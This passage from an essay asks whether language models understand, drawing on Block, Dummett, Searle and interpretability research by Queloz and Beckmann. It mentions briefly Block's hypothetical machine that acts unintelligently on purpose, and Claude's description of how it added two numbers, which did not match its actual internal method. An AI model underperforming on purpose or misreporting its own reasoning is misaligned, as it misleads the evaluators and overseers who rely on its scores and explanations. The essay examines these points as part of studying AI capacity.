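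In another experiment, models failed to balance parentheses because unreliable mechanisms overwhelmed reliable ones. When researchers strengthened the reliable ones, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100 per cent. Anyone who saw only the original score would have concluded that the models had not learned how to do the task.

People also fail for reasons unrelated to ability, such as tiredness or not wanting to cooperate. Block gives the example of an intelligent machine that believes it isn't in its interest to act intelligently. He therefore thinks that no pattern of behaviour is *necessary* for intelligence, and that at most intelligence requires the capacity for that behaviour. One failed test is weak evidence that a capacity is missing, but repeated failure is much better evidence if the machine has the relevant facts and the testers have varied the wording and given it time to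 reason.

### Do the demands keep shifting?

Defenders of these tests can reply that we judge other people by their answers too. An examiner checks a student's understanding by asking another question, preferably one the student hasn't seen, not by looking inside the student's brain. If a machine keeps answering new and varied questions correctly, it may seem unfair to demand more evidence. The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, thought that a robot that behaved like a speaker of a language would deserve credit for understanding it "with as much right as" a human speaker, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different.

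Gonçalves adds that the demands have changed before, which he links to the "AI effect": people assume that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, then decide that it doesn't once a machine succeeds. Turing was originally willing to use chess as a test, but his critics Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi dismissed it because it follows fixed rules, and they demanded mastery of human language instead. Now that machines have largely mastered language, Gonçalves asks who would have said beforehand that using it requires no intelligence.

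In 1948 Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. One person might think a machine intelligent, while another who had found out the rules of its behaviour would not.

The complaint is fair when someone proposes a test and rejects it only because a machine has passed. It doesn't apply to Searle, who said in 1980 that no performance would be enough and never changed his mind, or to those who predicted years in advance that programs would solve the Winograd schemas without understanding language. Some changes of mind are also reasonable. People who play chess well tend to plan and reason well in other areas, so it was natural to expect the same of machines until chess programs showed otherwise.

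The comparison with people also leaves out what an examiner already knows about a student, who has a human brain and learned language much as the examiner did. Given this background, a few good answers are convincing. Without it, a machine needs to give more answers, on more varied questions, to justify the same conclusion. Requiring this extra evidence doesn't necessarily mean applying a different standard.

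Dummett's and Block's positions are more similar than they seem. Block agrees that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that Martians were intelligent just because their minds worked differently from ours. He only denies that certain processes, such as looking up recorded replies, count as intelligence. As a machine answers a wider range of new questions, those processes become less plausible explanations of its success, and anyone who still denies that it understands should offer another explanation.

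### Looking inside the model

Researchers can partly check how a language model reaches an answer. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment in which researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt resembling a two-step trivia question, "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The researchers traced the answer through the model's *features*, patterns of internal activity that each seem to represent something. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". There was also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. The model therefore took both steps and also used a shortcut, which its answer alone could not have shown.

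In one medical example, researchers tested such an explanation by describing a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain in the upper abdomen, and asking the model which other symptom to look for. Its answer was visual disturbances. The symptoms in the question had activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and these had activated features for its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis of a problem with the bile ducts. The preeclampsia features had therefore helped cause the original answer.

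The same methods can show that a good score is misleading. Researchers trained GPT-2, an older language model, to reliably judge whether film reviews were favourable. They looked inside the model and found that it was partly using the names of actors who tended to appear in good or bad reviews, and replacing a name often reversed the verdict.

A model that uses a shortcut may still understand the problem, though. To add 36 and 59, Claude combined a rough estimate that the total was near 92 with a separate calculation that the last digit was 5. Either method alone would be unreliable, but together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the usual school method of carrying the one, which didn't match what it had done.

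Queloz and Beckmann conclude that language models contain many mechanisms of uneven quality, which may help or hinder one another. They propose that a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if its answer comes from mechanisms that reflect the structure of the subject, apply correctly to that case and control its output. On this definition, understanding comes in degrees and can vary between tasks. GPT-4o's poem would then have failed because the model's knowledge of rhyme didn't control its writing.

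Queloz and Beckmann designed the definition for someone who wants to know whether to trust an answer, and it suits that purpose. Block would probably regard this as the right kind of evidence, since it concerns how a system produces its replies. Searle would not be persuaded, because in his view features and their connections are still only symbols and rules.

Evidence from a model's internal activity is also hard to interpret. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) found that this activity could predict whether a model would classify a text as coherent before it gave its verdict. The text's length and the words in it were poor predictors, so the signal wasn't just a response to surface features. But the paper does not claim that the signal is a concept of coherence, which would require showing that it works for new kinds of rules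 and in other models, and that it contributes to the verdict.

Most of the detailed findings come from models much smaller than the leading ones, which are too complex for anyone to reverse-engineer completely. Researchers' diagrams of a model's reasoning are approximations, and each describes only one answer. For larger models, Queloz and Beckmann suggest supplementing the internal evidence with unfamiliar questions, rewordings that shouldn't change the answer and small edits that should. They would also check whether a model that can do a task can explain it, predict results and find mistakes in other attempts. Trivia writers and benchmark designers already use several of these checks, but a single score for right answers doesn't show how a model did on each.
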